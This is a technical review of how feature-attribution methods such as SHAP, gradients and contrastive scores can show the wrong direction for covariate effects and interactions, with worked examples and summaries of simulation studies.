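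Separate lines don't always have the right signs. Call the true slopes in two equal groups s₀ and s₁, and let x be independent of the group. The main effect is the average of the two slopes, and x receives only half of each group's departure from it. The slope of the scores in group 0 is then

(3s₀ + s₁)/4

and in group 1 it is (s₀ + 3s₁)/4. If the true slopes are −1 and +5, the scores have slopes of +0.5 and +3.5. An analyst who plots group 0 on its own would conclude that x raises the output there, when in fact it lowers it. The error is not due to sampling or training, since these are exact Shapley values of an exactly known function.

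The baseline matters again here, because it cancels out of the slope only when the covariate has no interactions. If the Shapley values are computed relative to a single reference person in group 0 with x = 0, the slopes of the scores are −1 and +2, which have the right signs.

### Averages over a dataset

In a linear model, a covariate's SHAP scores are β(x − x̄), which average to zero for any β when the dataset is also the baseline. Global summaries of SHAP therefore usually average the absolute scores. For the linear model, this gives |β| times the average distance from the mean, so coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5 give the same average, and the direction of the effect cannot be recovered from it.

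A feature can even come first in such a ranking without having an overall direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *φ-Table*, prove this with a function that adds a U-shaped effect of one feature to a straight-line effect of another. With f = X₁² + X₂ and independent standard normal inputs, the average absolute Shapley values are about 0.97 for X₁ and 0.80 for X₂, so X₁ ranks first even though its best linear coefficient is zero.

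A more direct way to estimate direction is to move the covariate and watch the output. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024), in *Marginal effects for non-linear prediction functions*, define a feature effect as the direction and size of the change in the prediction when the feature's value changes. They describe two ways to compute it for a row of data. The derivative version takes the slope of the fitted function at that row. For a chosen step h, the forward version computes the difference whose sign defines the effect direction:

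f̂(x + h, z) − f̂(x, z)

Averaging either quantity over all rows gives the average marginal effect. For a linear model with a step of one unit, both quantities equal β in every row, and neither requires choosing a baseline.

The two versions can give opposite directions when the function is curved. For x² at x = −0.25, the derivative is −0.5, which suggests that the output falls as x increases. But increasing x by one unit, to 0.75, raises the output from 0.0625 to 0.5625. Scholbeck and colleagues prefer the forward version because it gives the exact change in the prediction for the chosen step. It also works for decision trees, whose derivative is zero almost everywhere. However, the step may lead to inputs unlike any in the training data, where the fitted function is unreliable.

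For categorical features, Scholbeck and colleagues describe a common approach that sets every row to a reference category, switches it to another category and records the change in the prediction. A feature with k categories then has k − 1 effects per row. If the categories are unordered, a positive effect means only that the prediction is higher than it is for the reference category, so changing the reference can change the sign.

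An average marginal effect can hide the same things as a fitted slope. It is +1 for X₃² on the range from −1 to 2, and zero for x − 2xg. In individual rows, however, the derivative of x − 2xg is −1 in group 1 and +1 in group 0, which is correct in both sign and size. In the example with slopes of −1 and +5, the derivative is also correct in each group, while the Shapley slope in group 0 has the wrong sign. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore advise against using one global average. They divide the data into subgroups with similar effects, for example with a regression tree fitted to the individual effects, and average within each subgroup. For x − 2xg, such a tree would need only one split, on g.

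### A linear summary of the features that SHAP selects

Kim and colleagues keep the SHAP ranking but take the direction of each effect from a regression. To build their φ-table, they select the k features with the largest average absolute SHAP values, standardize these features and the model's predictions, and fit a linear regression of the predictions on the features. The sign of each coefficient gives the direction. If the coefficient's confidence interval includes zero, they mark the direction as ambiguous.

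The team first tested this on a known formula without training a model. The data contained two features with linear effects, a symmetric nonlinear feature, an interacting pair, a correlated proxy, a redundant mixture and a noise feature. Over 100 repetitions, the regression always gave the two linear features the right sign. On average, 56% of the features that SHAP selected had no clear direction. In 7% of cases, the regression gave a strong direction to features designed to have none.

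In the next test, the team took the covariates of seven real datasets, generated an outcome from a known formula and trained a random forest on it, with 30 repetitions per dataset. The formula had linear, nonlinear, sinusoidal and interaction terms. The results for four of the datasets show how widely performance varied:

| Covariates from | Sign accuracy | Share of the forest's variation that the linear summary explains |
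|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Power plant | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Bike sharing | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| California housing | 0.75 | 0.22 |

These accuracies are less informative than they look because the test takes its "true" signs from the same linear regression on the forest's predictions, computed on the full sample. The test therefore measures whether part of the data reproduces the summary of the whole, not whether the forest learned the directions in the formula. In the power-plant row, the signs are almost perfectly reproducible even though the linear summary describes very little of what the model does.

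The table is most useful as a warning that readers who see only an importance ranking may look for a positive or negative effect that the model doesn't consistently show. When the team trained a forest on real California house prices, average occupancy was the second most important feature by SHAP, but its coefficient was −0.03, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.07.

There is less evidence on neural networks. In an additional check on four datasets, Kim and colleagues replaced the forest with a multilayer perceptron, an ordinary network of fully connected layers. The share of selected features with an ambiguous direction ranged from zero for concrete strength to 42% for bike sharing. They did not measure sign accuracy in this check, so the sign results for trained models all come from random forests. The method would also classify the direction of x's effect as ambiguous in x − 2xg, which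 is correct for the average effect but not for the effect in either group.

### A simulation with additive effects

Koenen and Wright ran the most systematic test of attribution methods on networks with known effects. They generated outcomes from

Y = β₀ + β₁g(X₁) + … + βₚg(Xₚ) + noise

with independent covariates. The function g was a straight line, a piecewise linear curve or a function with jumps. In the main simulation there were 12 covariates with equal effect sizes, either all continuous or all categorical. The categories had 4 or 12 equally likely levels, with effects spaced evenly from −1 to 1. The team repeated each setting 200 times, trained a network with three hidden layers each time, and explained its predictions for 1,000 test rows.

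For each covariate, they computed the correlation between its scores and its true contributions βⱼg(xⱼ) across the test rows. In an additive model, changing the baseline only shifts the scores by a constant, which doesn't affect this correlation. For a linear effect, the slope of the scores gives the right direction if the correlation is strongly positive and the wrong direction if it is negative.

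The study sorts the methods into four groups:

| Group | Methods | Reference for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-sensitive | Gradient, its absolute value (saliency), SmoothGrad | None |
| Fixed-reference | Gradient times input, its smoothed version, several forms of LRP | Usually zero |
| Reference-based | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | One chosen input, here zero or the feature means |
| Shapley-based | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | Many rows of data |

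SmoothGrad averages the gradient over slightly noisy copies of the input. DeepSHAP averages DeepLIFT over many baselines, and expected gradients does the same with integrated gradients. Both approximate Shapley values.

The team also varied how they prepared the data. They left continuous covariates unchanged, converted them to z-scores (minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation) or divided them by their largest absolute value. They coded categorical covariates in four ways. For a covariate with levels A to D, label coding replaces the levels with the numbers 1 to 4. One-hot coding creates four columns, each of which is 1 for one level and 0 otherwise. Dummy coding drops one of these columns, so one level is 0 in all the remaining columns. Binary coding writes each level's number in binary, with one column per digit. When a covariate had several columns, the team added their scores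 together.

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, with the feature means as the baseline, correlated highly and consistently with the true contributions, as did the Shapley-based methods. With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT did worse on label-coded categories, and on unscaled and max-scaled data as the effects became more complex. Gradient times input and the basic form of LRP did well for linear effects and most categories but were worse and less stable for nonlinear effects. One variant of LRP, which weights positive and negative contributions differently, was close to guessing for nonlinear effects and dummy-coded categories.

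The three prediction-sensitive methods failed for every type of effect, with negative correlations for categorical covariates. For continuous covariates, however, this is a poor test of whether a gradient gives the right direction. If the true effect is 2x, a perfect network has a gradient of 2 in every row. The true contribution varies from row to row but the gradient doesn't, so any correlation between them comes from small errors in the network. In Koenen and Wright's example with four covariates, the gradients for the three linear terms were all close to the true value of 1. They gave the right direction but didn't show how much each feature contributed to a given prediction.

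A second simulation gave four covariates a weak effect (0.1), four a medium effect (0.4) and four a strong effect (1). For binary covariates, the gradient methods had strongly negative correlations. Koenen and Wright suspect that the networks behave unusually between and beyond 0 and 1. The training data contain only these two values, so they constrain a network's outputs at 0 and 1 but not its slope there. For example, a network might learn 1.5x − 0.5x². Its output rises correctly from 0 to 1, but its slope falls from 1.5 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 1. The gradient is higher where the contribution is lower, so the correlation is −1, even though both gradients have the right sign.

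That harmless explanation cannot account for the negative correlations that gradient times input also had for binary covariates with weak effects. This score is always zero at x = 0 and equals the gradient at x = 1, so its correlation with the true contributions can be negative only if the average gradient at x = 1 has the wrong sign. Anyone who read the effect's direction from the gradients of those networks would have got it wrong. The forward difference f̂(1, z) − f̂(0, z) avoids the problem because it uses only values that occur in the data. One-hot coding, which the team used for the four-level categories, also removed the negative correlations of gradient times input.

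The reference-based and Shapley-based methods identified the true effects in all settings of this second simulation. The Shapley-based methods tended to perform better for weak and medium effects. DeepLIFT with the RevealCancel rule and its DeepSHAP extension did especially well for binary and categorical covariates.

A third simulation tested only whether each method could identify the relevant covariates. Ten of the 20 covariates had an effect, and these ten should have received the largest absolute scores. The plain gradient separated them from the rest almost perfectly for linear effects and for categories, even with little training data. Methods with a single baseline were much weaker here, even when the baseline was the feature means. The Shapley-based methods were the most reliable overall. So a method can find the relevant covariates very well and still give scores that do not follow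 their contributions, or the reverse.

The differences between codings partly reflect how well the networks fit the data. With 12 levels, the networks explained 48% of the outcome's variation on test data under one-hot coding but only 37% under label or dummy coding. The correlations are with the true formula, so a worse network lowers them too. For the function with jumps, the networks explained 57% to 60% of the variation, compared with 23% for a linear model, so they had learned much of the nonlinear shape but not all of it.

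Koenen and Wright state that their data had no correlated covariates or interactions, and they leave interactions to future work. This restriction matters for reading direction because the slope of exact Shapley values must be right when the function is additive and the covariates are independent. The high correlations show that fast approximations on imperfect networks come close to this ideal, but they are not evidence about effects that reverse between groups, where even exact Shapley values can have the wrong slope.

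### What the scores for one prediction cannot reveal

Estimating a slope requires many rows, but an analyst often has the scores for only one prediction, such as one patient's. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that such scores can be useless for inferring what the model would do if a feature changed.

The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores sum to the prediction minus the output, or average output, at the baseline. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient because it isn't complete.

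The theorem also concerns one kind of question: how the output behaves when a feature moves within a limited range around its current value. It requires a class of models in which a function can keep its shape within that range while changing freely outside it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) calls such classes moderately rich and notes that neural networks easily meet the condition.

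Two functions of one feature are enough to show the problem:

f₁(x) = x − 2 · max(0, x − 0.5)

f₂(x) = −x + ⅔ · max(0, x − 0.5)

Consider two functions of one feature that are both 0 at the input, x = 0, and −1 at the baseline, x = 2. Every complete method must give the feature a score of +1 for either function, yet between −0.5 and 0.5 the first function rises and the second falls. A small ReLU network can compute either one. If the model adds functions of other features, this feature's score stays the same by linearity. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the +1 which function produced it. The same example works when the baseline is a whole dataset, if the functions are changed outside the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 so that their averages over the dataset match.

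In this theorem, a rule that looks at the scores and answers "rises" or "falls" is "no better than random guessing" if its sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1. Sensitivity is how often the rule answers "rises" for a rising model, and specificity is how often it answers "falls" for a falling one, taking the least favourable model in each case. Someone who ignores the scores and answers "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which add up to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the scores can exceed that sum. In the example, f₁ and f₂ have the same score, so any accuracy the rule gains on one is lost on the other.

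The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that the scores of a typical trained network mislead half of the time. It is compatible with Koenen and Wright's high correlations, which come from 1,000 rows per network and simple additive effects. In the age example, dividing the score by the distance from the baseline recovers the right direction, but the theorem rules out every such correction for flexible models.

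The theorem does not apply to linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere. It also does not apply to gradients when the change is very small, because the slope at a point determines the effect of a very small step. Nor does it apply to repeated queries of the model, whatever the size of the change. In the example, one more evaluation at x = 0.5 gives 0.5 for f₁ and −0.5 for f₂, which settles the direction for that step.

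In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) later studied how simple a model has to be for its explanations to be useful. They consider an analyst who knows only that the model belongs to some class of functions. They call an explanation informative if it makes the set of remaining candidates less complex, which they measure by how well the set can fit random labels. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but becomes informative if the trees have a limited depth. Gradients are uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions but informative for functions with limited slopes and curvature. Whether a score is useful therefore depends heavily on what the analyst already knows about the model class.

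The result for gradients shows how narrow their escape from the impossibility theorem is. Günther and colleagues consider functions that follow a straight line except for tiny, steep wiggles. One such function is

f(x) = x − 0.02 · sin(100x)

The function stays within 0.02 of the line f = x. Its slope at zero is 1 − 2 = −1, so the gradient correctly predicts a decrease for a very small step but is wrong about any step of practical size. Two evaluations of the function are enough to show that moving from 0 to 0.5 raises the output by about 0.505.

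## Interactions between an input and a category

The levels of a categorical covariate such as sex, clinic or treatment have no natural order, so the sign of a level's score, like the sign of its effect, depends on what the method compares that level with. Suppose a model adds 1 to its output for patients at clinic A, 2 at clinic B and 6 at clinic C, whatever their other characteristics:

| Compared with | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
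|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 0 | +1 | +5 |
| Clinic B | −1 | 0 | +4 |
| Clinic C | −5 | −4 | 0 |
| The average patient, if the clinics are equally large | −2 | −1 | +3 |
| The average patient, if 80% go to A and 10% to each of the others | −0.6 | +0.4 | +4.4 |

The last two rows are Shapley values with the dataset as the baseline. Clinic B's score changes sign when the mix of patients changes, although the model stays the same. But Clinic C's score is 4 higher than B's in every row, so comparing two levels gives a stable direction.

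The choice of reference level can also change the coefficients of the other covariates. In a regression table for the running example f = x − 2xg, the coefficient of x is +1 if group 0 is the reference and −1 if group 1 is. Each coefficient is the slope of x in the reference group, but a reader can easily mistake it for an overall effect.

### Reading the scores group by group

The Shapley values for the running example follow from four averages. The function equals x(1 − 2g), x has a mean of zero, the two groups are equally large, and x is independent of g:

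- With neither feature known, the average output is 0.
- With only x known, it is ½x + ½(−x) = 0.
- With only g known, it is 0, because x averages to zero in each group.
- With both known, the output is x(1 − 2g).

Whichever feature comes first adds nothing, and the other then adds the entire output. Each feature comes second in one of the two orders, so both get a score of ½x(1 − 2g):

| x | g | Output | Score of x | Score of g |
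|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

This explains the half-size slopes in the previous section, which were +½ in group 0 and −½ in group 1, with a flat line for the pooled points. The score of g also shows only half of the effect. At x = 2, moving from group 0 to group 1 lowers the output by 4 but the score of g by only 2. At x = −2, the same move increases both.

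The scores of g contain the missing half of each slope. If x interacts only with g, adding the two features' scores and plotting the sum against x within each group restores the full slope. In the earlier example with true slopes of −1 and +5, the scores of x had a slope of +0.5 in group 0. The scores of g have a slope of −1.5 in that group, so the sum has the true slope of −1.

Another fix is to compute the Shapley values separately for each group, with only that group's rows as the baseline. Then g never changes, so its score is zero and x receives the whole effect. Herbinger and colleagues build this step into GADGET, an algorithm that searches for the groups. It tries many ways to split the data in two and keeps the split that makes a feature's effects on individual rows most similar within each part.

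The test of GADGET used a neural network trained on a close variant of the running example. The slope of X₁ was +3 when X₃ was positive and −3 otherwise, X₃ also had an effect of its own, and a third input had no effect. The network had one hidden layer with 10 nodes, was trained on 500 rows and explained 94% of the variation in new data. Its partial dependence curve for X₁ was nearly flat. GADGET split the data at X₃ = −0.003, almost exactly at the true boundary, which removed 98.6% of the variation between the individual curves for X₁. Shapley values computed on the whole dataset showed slopes of half the true size in the two parts, consistent with the calculation above.

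In a larger run, the team trained 30 networks on 1,000 rows each. When X₁ and X₃ were independent, the algorithm always split first on X₃, with both Shapley values and partial dependence. It made mistakes only when the two inputs had a correlation of 0.9.

Recomputing Shapley values after each split matters more when several features jointly determine the slope. Shapley values divide a joint effect equally among the features involved, so each of three features gets a third and each of four gets a quarter. In another simulation by Herbinger and colleagues, which used tree ensembles, the slope of X₁ took five values between −5 and 4, depending on the signs of up to three other inputs. When GADGET computed the Shapley values for boosted trees only once, it found the first boundary in every repetition but the later ones in only 10%. When it recomputed the values after each split, it found the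 later ones in 87%.

### A simulated interaction between diet and sex

Orsini, Moore and Wolk (2022) applied the group-wise reading to a realistic medical question in *Interaction Analysis Based on Shapley Values and Extreme Gradient Boosting*. They modelled their simulation on 47,770 Swedish men and women, of whom 21,978 died during 20 years of follow-up. The inputs were a healthy diet, sex, age, smoking and seven other characteristics, each reduced to two levels. In the simulated data, a healthy diet multiplied the odds of death by 0.75 for men and by 0.70, 0.65 or 0.60 for women. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of the three values for women.

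They analysed each dataset with a logistic regression that included a term for the interaction between diet and sex. They also used XGBoost, a program for boosted decision trees, without specifying the interaction. To turn XGBoost's SHAP values into odds ratios, the team averaged the values for diet in each of the four combinations of diet and sex. Within each sex, they subtracted the average for an unhealthy diet from the average for a healthy one and took the exponential of the difference.

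| True odds ratios (men, women) | Regression detects an interaction | Regression gets its sign right | SHAP gets its sign right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.70 | 28% | 93% | 86% |
| 0.75, 0.65 | 83% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.75, 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Here the sign is right if the estimated benefit is greater for women. Orsini and colleagues conclude that SHAP was better at detecting larger interactions. However, the detection rates come from a significance test in the logistic regression. The study had no such test for the SHAP values and scored them only on the sign. It also had no case in which men and women benefit equally. In such data the two SHAP odds ratios would still differ slightly by chance, so the 86% does not show how often an analyst would see an interaction that isn't there.

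Orsini and colleagues also found that the SHAP odds ratios for men and women lay closer together than those from the regression, so an analyst who takes them at face value would underestimate how much the benefit differs between the sexes. The half-size rule predicts this. For true odds ratios of 0.75 for men and 0.60 for women, exact Shapley values of a perfect model would give about 0.71 and 0.64, if diet is independent of sex. In the real cohort, XGBoost and SHAP gave 0.74 and 0.72, close to the 0.74 and 0.71 that the rule predicts from the regression's odds ratios of 0.75 and 0.70.

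The model was not a neural network, so the sign rates may not apply to networks. A tree can represent an interaction between two yes-no inputs with a few splits, whereas a network has to build it from curved functions and may learn a different version in each training run. The sample was also far larger than in most of the network simulations described so far. A healthy diet lowered mortality in both sexes, so the study tested which sex benefits more, which is easier to determine with SHAP than whether an effect reverses.

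### When the category is the outcome

A network that sorts its inputs into several classes computes one logit z for each class and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, so the probabilities do not change, even if the amount depends on the inputs. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that such a shift changes the gradient of every logit but not the training loss. They call individual logits and their gradients "meaningless on their own". *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes a numerical check with 10 classes, in which 100 equivalent versions of a network's last layer gave probabilities that differed only by rounding error.

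Three networks with a single input x show what this does to an attribution. The score for class 1 is the change in its logit between a baseline of 0 and x = 2:

| Logits of classes 1, 2 and 3 | Score of x for class 1 | Probability of class 1 at x = 0 | Probability of class 1 at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, 2x, 0 | +2 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 0, x, −x | 0 | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| −x, 0, −2x | −2 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

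All three networks make identical predictions for every x, so the data give no reason to prefer one. In the first, the logit of class 1 rises with x, but its probability falls because the logit of class 2 rises faster. A penalty on large weights would favour the second network, whose squared slopes add up to 2 instead of 5, and in that network x appears to have no effect on class 1.

The probability of class 1 is 1/(1 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which peaks at x = 0. Raising x from −2 to 0 increases the probability from 0.12 to 0.33, and raising x further lowers it, so no constant slope could describe the effect of x correctly.

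Interactions between inputs are also affected, because adding the same term to every logit does not change the predicted probabilities. For example, if the logits are x₁, x₂ and 0, adding 3x₁x₂ to each gives every logit a strong interaction. An interaction score computed from one class's logit can therefore reflect an effect that has no influence on the probabilities. Networks with a single logit for yes-no outcomes do not have this problem, because that logit already compares the two classes.

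### Explaining one class against another

Contrastive attribution explains the difference between two logits. Anything added to both cancels, and the difference has a definite meaning as the log odds of one class against the other:

zₐ − z_b = log(pₐ / p_b)

In all three networks above, the score of x at x = 2 is −2 for class 1 against class 2 and +2 for class 1 against class 3. Both scores are right, because as x goes from 0 to 2, the odds of class 1 against class 2 fall from 1 to 0.14, and its odds against class 3 rise from 1 to 7.4. An effect on an output class has a direction only relative to another class, just as the effect of a categorical input's level has a direction only relative to another level. With gradients, integrated gradients or Shapley values, an analyst can get the contrastive score by subtracting the second class's score from the first's, and the same subtraction works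 for second differences.

The log scale also suits a natural definition of "no interaction" in classification. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021), in *PredDiff*, argue that two features do not interact if they are independent within every class. Under that definition, the features' contributions multiply, and changes in the raw probability mix them. Blücher and colleagues therefore measure changes in the log probability of a class, although this leaves a term that reflects the dependence between the features across the whole population. In the comparison of two classes, Bayes' rule makes that term cancel:

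log(pₐ / p_b) = constant + log[P(x₁|a) / P(x₁|b)] + log[P(x₂|a) / P(x₂|b)]

With more than two classes, there are many pairs of classes to compare. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) handles them together by giving each feature a vector of shares, one per class. A feature's contrastive score for a pair of classes is the logarithm of the ratio between its two shares.

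Another solution is to compare a class with a weighted average of all its rivals, giving more likely rivals more weight. Wang and Wang proposed this "weighted contrast" in 2022 and showed that, for most gradient-based methods, it amounts to explaining the probability instead of the logit. In the example at x = 2, the rivals of class 1 are class 2, with a weight of 0.98, and class 3, with a weight of 0.02. The weighted contrast of the slopes is 1 − (0.98 · 2 + 0.02 · 0) = −0.96, which correctly indicates that the probability of class 1 is falling. The contrast is zero at x = 0, where the probability is level, and +0.96 at x = −2, where it is rising.

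Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the tests of this method on image classifiers. They changed the pixels of photographs slightly in the direction of each type of gradient. Changes along the ordinary gradient raised the logit of the target class, while changes along the weighted contrast, or along a simple contrast with the strongest rival, raised the target class's probability and the network's accuracy.

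In a second experiment, with photographs of birds, the runner-up species had an average probability of 0.288 relative to the top species. Eriksson and colleagues blurred everything except the regions that an attribution method had scored as evidence against the runner-up, which should lower its relative probability. That probability rose to 0.402 with GradCAM, a method that scores image regions, applied to the logit, and fell to 0.199 with the weighted contrast. Blurring removes information and may push any two classes towards equal probabilities, which could explain part of the rise but not the difference between the methods.

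Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, apply integrated gradients to the difference between two logits and attribute it to visual patterns extracted from the network's last hidden layer. For beagles against English foxhounds, some patterns that were very important for "beagle" had little effect on the difference because they raised both logits. Another pattern, moderately important for "beagle", shifted the difference towards the foxhound. Visser and colleagues also split each pattern's contrastive score into its effects on the two logits. This brings back the original ambiguity, because adding the same function to every logit changes the two parts by equal and opposite amounts, so only their sum depends on the predictions alone.

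These image studies show that contrastive scores describe the network's choices better, but the true effects in photographs are unknown. Benchmarks with planted features come closer to providing a known answer. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (2025) hides a class-specific wave at a known place in a noisy series and checks whether the attributions locate it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants triggers in images. It reports that explaining logits locates the triggers better than explaining probabilities, and that the gap shrinks as the number of classes grows. Both benchmarks test whether attributions locate a feature, but not whether they recover the direction of its effect.

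*AttributionLab* (2023) specifies the signs of effects. Its synthetic images contain pixels of several colours, and the correct class is the most common colour. It defines the true contributions as +1 for pixels of the winning colour, −1 for pixels of other colours and 0 for the background. However, a network that counts each colour and uses the counts as logits would classify every image correctly, even though the other colours have an effect of 0 on the winning logit. If the effect is measured on the difference between the winner's logit and the runner-up's, the runner-up's pixels have an effect of −1 and a third colour's pixels still have 0. Even when the effects are known, a benchmark therefore has to state which classes it compares before a sign can be judged wrong.

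The obvious test for tabular data is to draw outcomes from known logits, train a network and compare its contrastive scores with the true logit differences. No such simulation seems to have been published.

### Writing the network as a sum of category effects

When every input is categorical, a network's logits can be written out exactly. Zamuner and De Los Rios (2021), in *Interpretable Neural Networks Based Classifiers for Categorical Inputs*, start from one-hot coding. Since its columns contain only zeros and ones, and 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, higher powers of a column add nothing new. The usual infinite series for a smooth function therefore shrinks to a finite sum:

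z = W + Σᵢ Wᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ Wᵢⱼ + …

Here W is a constant, Wᵢ is a coefficient for the level that feature i takes, and Wᵢⱼ is a coefficient for the combination of levels that features i and j take. Further terms cover three or more features. Each class has its own set of coefficients. To obtain a pair's coefficient, the method computes four outputs:

Wᵢⱼ = z(both columns on) − z(only i on) − z(only j on) + z(all columns off)

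This is a second difference, but it starts from an input that cannot occur, such as a person who belongs to no sex or diet category. The raw coefficients therefore depend on how the network behaves where it had no training data.

The coefficients also depend on the choice of reference levels. In the running example with x restricted to −1 and 1, using x = −1 and group 0 as the reference levels gives coefficients of −1 for the constant, +2 for x = 1, +2 for group 1 and −4 for the pair. Using group 1 as the reference instead gives +1 for the constant, −2 for x = 1, −2 for group 0 and +4 for the pair. Both sets give the same outputs, but the apparent main effects have opposite signs.

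Zamuner and De Los Rios settle the choice with a zero-sum rule, which requires the coefficients to average to zero over the levels of each feature. For a pair, the rule subtracts the row average and the column average from each entry in the table of coefficients and adds back the overall average. The removed averages move into the single-feature terms. In the running example, the constant and both main effects become zero, and the pair's coefficients represent the whole function. In group 0 they are +1 for x = 1 and −1 for x = −1, and in group 1 the signs are reversed. If the rule covers every order, the result depends only on outputs for possible inputs. In practice, Zamuner and De Los Rios apply it to single features and pairs and report that higher orders make little difference.

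Biologists face the same choice with Potts models, which score a protein sequence by adding terms for single positions and for pairs of positions. *Inference of compressed Potts graphical models* (2019) lists several common reference levels, including the most frequent amino acid, the least frequent, and the one in a natural reference sequence. *Revealing evolutionary constraints on proteins through sequence analysis* (2018) notes that a reference sequence makes the effect of each mutation easy to interpret, and that the zero-sum rule attributes as little as possible to interactions. *PHASE* (2026), a model of protein shapes, uses the zero-sum rule for its pair terms.

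The zero-sum rule gives every level equal weight, however rare it is. If 90% of the rows in the running example were in group 0, the average slope of x over the data would be 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, but the zero-sum main effect would still be zero. Either weighting is valid, but a simulation study has to use the same one for the true effects and the estimates.

Zamuner and De Los Rios tested how much of a network the first terms capture. Their first network recognised handwritten digits whose pixels were either black or white, and it classified 91.4% of new images correctly. The sum of the single-pixel and pair terms reached 90.8%, and the single-pixel terms alone 72.5%. Other networks predicted each amino acid in a protein from the rest of the sequence. For these, the single-position terms were enough in most cases, but the pair terms clearly improved the prediction in several.

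High accuracy shows that the short sum is a good substitute for the network, but neither dataset has known effects to compare the coefficients with. The paper also summarises each pair by the sum of its squared coefficients, which discards the direction. The zero-sum rule averages over the levels of the inputs but not over the output classes, so a single class's coefficients still change when the same function is added to every logit. Subtracting one class's coefficients from another's cancels that function.

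*Reconstruction of Pairwise Interactions using Energy-Based Models* (2020) studies a related problem using categorical data generated with known pairwise effects and higher-order effects. A model with only pairwise effects may distort them to fit the higher-order ones, so the paper adds a neural network to capture what the pairwise effects cannot. The expansion by Zamuner and De Los Rios does not seem to have been tested in a comparable way.

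The diet study has eleven yes-no inputs with only 2,048 possible combinations, so a computer could evaluate a trained network on all of them and calculate every coefficient exactly. The interaction between diet and sex would then appear at its full size in the log odds, and any remaining error would come from the network's training.

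## Measuring interactions from the network's outputs

The four-output calculation from the previous section also works for continuous covariates. To measure how two covariates interact for one person, an analyst chooses a reference value for each and runs the network on four inputs. In the running example f = x − 2xg, take a person with x = 2 in group 1 and a reference value of 0 for both covariates:

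| Input | x | g | Output | Sign in the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both actual values | 2 | 1 | −2 | + |
| x at its reference | 0 | 1 | 0 | − |
| g at its reference | 2 | 0 | 2 | − |
| Both at their references | 0 | 0 | 0 | + |

The second difference is −2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −4. Raising x from 0 to 2 lowers the output by 2 in group 1 and raises it by 2 in group 0, and the difference between these effects is −4. This difference grows with the person's distance from the reference, so the analyst divides it by the product of the two distances, 2 · 1, and gets −2, the coefficient of xg in the formula. Dividing also gives the same sign on either side of the reference. For a person with x = −2 in group 1, the second difference is +4, but the distance in x is −2, so the result is again −2.

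### Scores that work like regression coefficients

Shao, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Clinical Data Analysis by Explaining Interaction Effects between Covariates*, apply this calculation to networks that predict yes-or-no outcomes. They wanted scores that clinicians could read like the coefficients of a logistic regression. Write f for the network's logit and rⱼ for the reference value of covariate xⱼ. Their impact score describes one covariate:

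[f(xⱼ) − f(rⱼ)] / (xⱼ − rⱼ)

Their interaction score describes a pair:

[f(xⱼ, xₖ) − f(rⱼ, xₖ) − f(xⱼ, rₖ) + f(rⱼ, rₖ)] / [(xⱼ − rⱼ)(xₖ − rₖ)]

All other covariates keep the person's own values. Someone whose value equals the reference has no score, because the formula would divide by zero. The population score is the average of the individual scores.

Dividing a contribution by the distance from the reference turns it into an effect, as in the earlier age example. Zeng-Treitler, Shao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining AI models for clinical research*, tested impact scores on networks trained on simulated data. The scores correlated above 0.99 with those from the true formulas. On real clinical data, their correlations with the odds ratios from logistic regressions ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, but nobody knows which of the two measures is closer to the truth in that data.

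The interaction score equals the interaction coefficient when the model is a logistic regression. Suppose the logit is a + bx₁ + cx₂ + dx₁x₂, and follow each term through the four outputs:

- The constant a enters twice with a plus and twice with a minus, so it cancels.
- The term in b gives b(x₁ − r₁ − x₁ + r₁) = 0.
- The term in c gives c(x₂ − x₂ − r₂ + r₂) = 0.
- The term in d gives d(x₁x₂ − r₁x₂ − x₁r₂ + r₁r₂) = d(x₁ − r₁)(x₂ − r₂).

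Dividing by the two distances leaves d, for every person and every choice of reference values. Any term in only one of the two covariates cancels in the same way, even if it is curved.

The proof works only on the logit scale, because the terms no longer cancel after the logistic function converts the logit to a probability. An interaction can even have opposite signs on the two scales, as the earlier mentoring example showed. Ai and Norton warned economists about this in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* (2003). In an example from Simonsohn's *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (2017), the logit is x₁ + x₂ + 0.25x₁x₂. The interaction coefficient is positive, but the second difference of the probabilities between x₂ = 1 and x₂ = 2 is −0.08.

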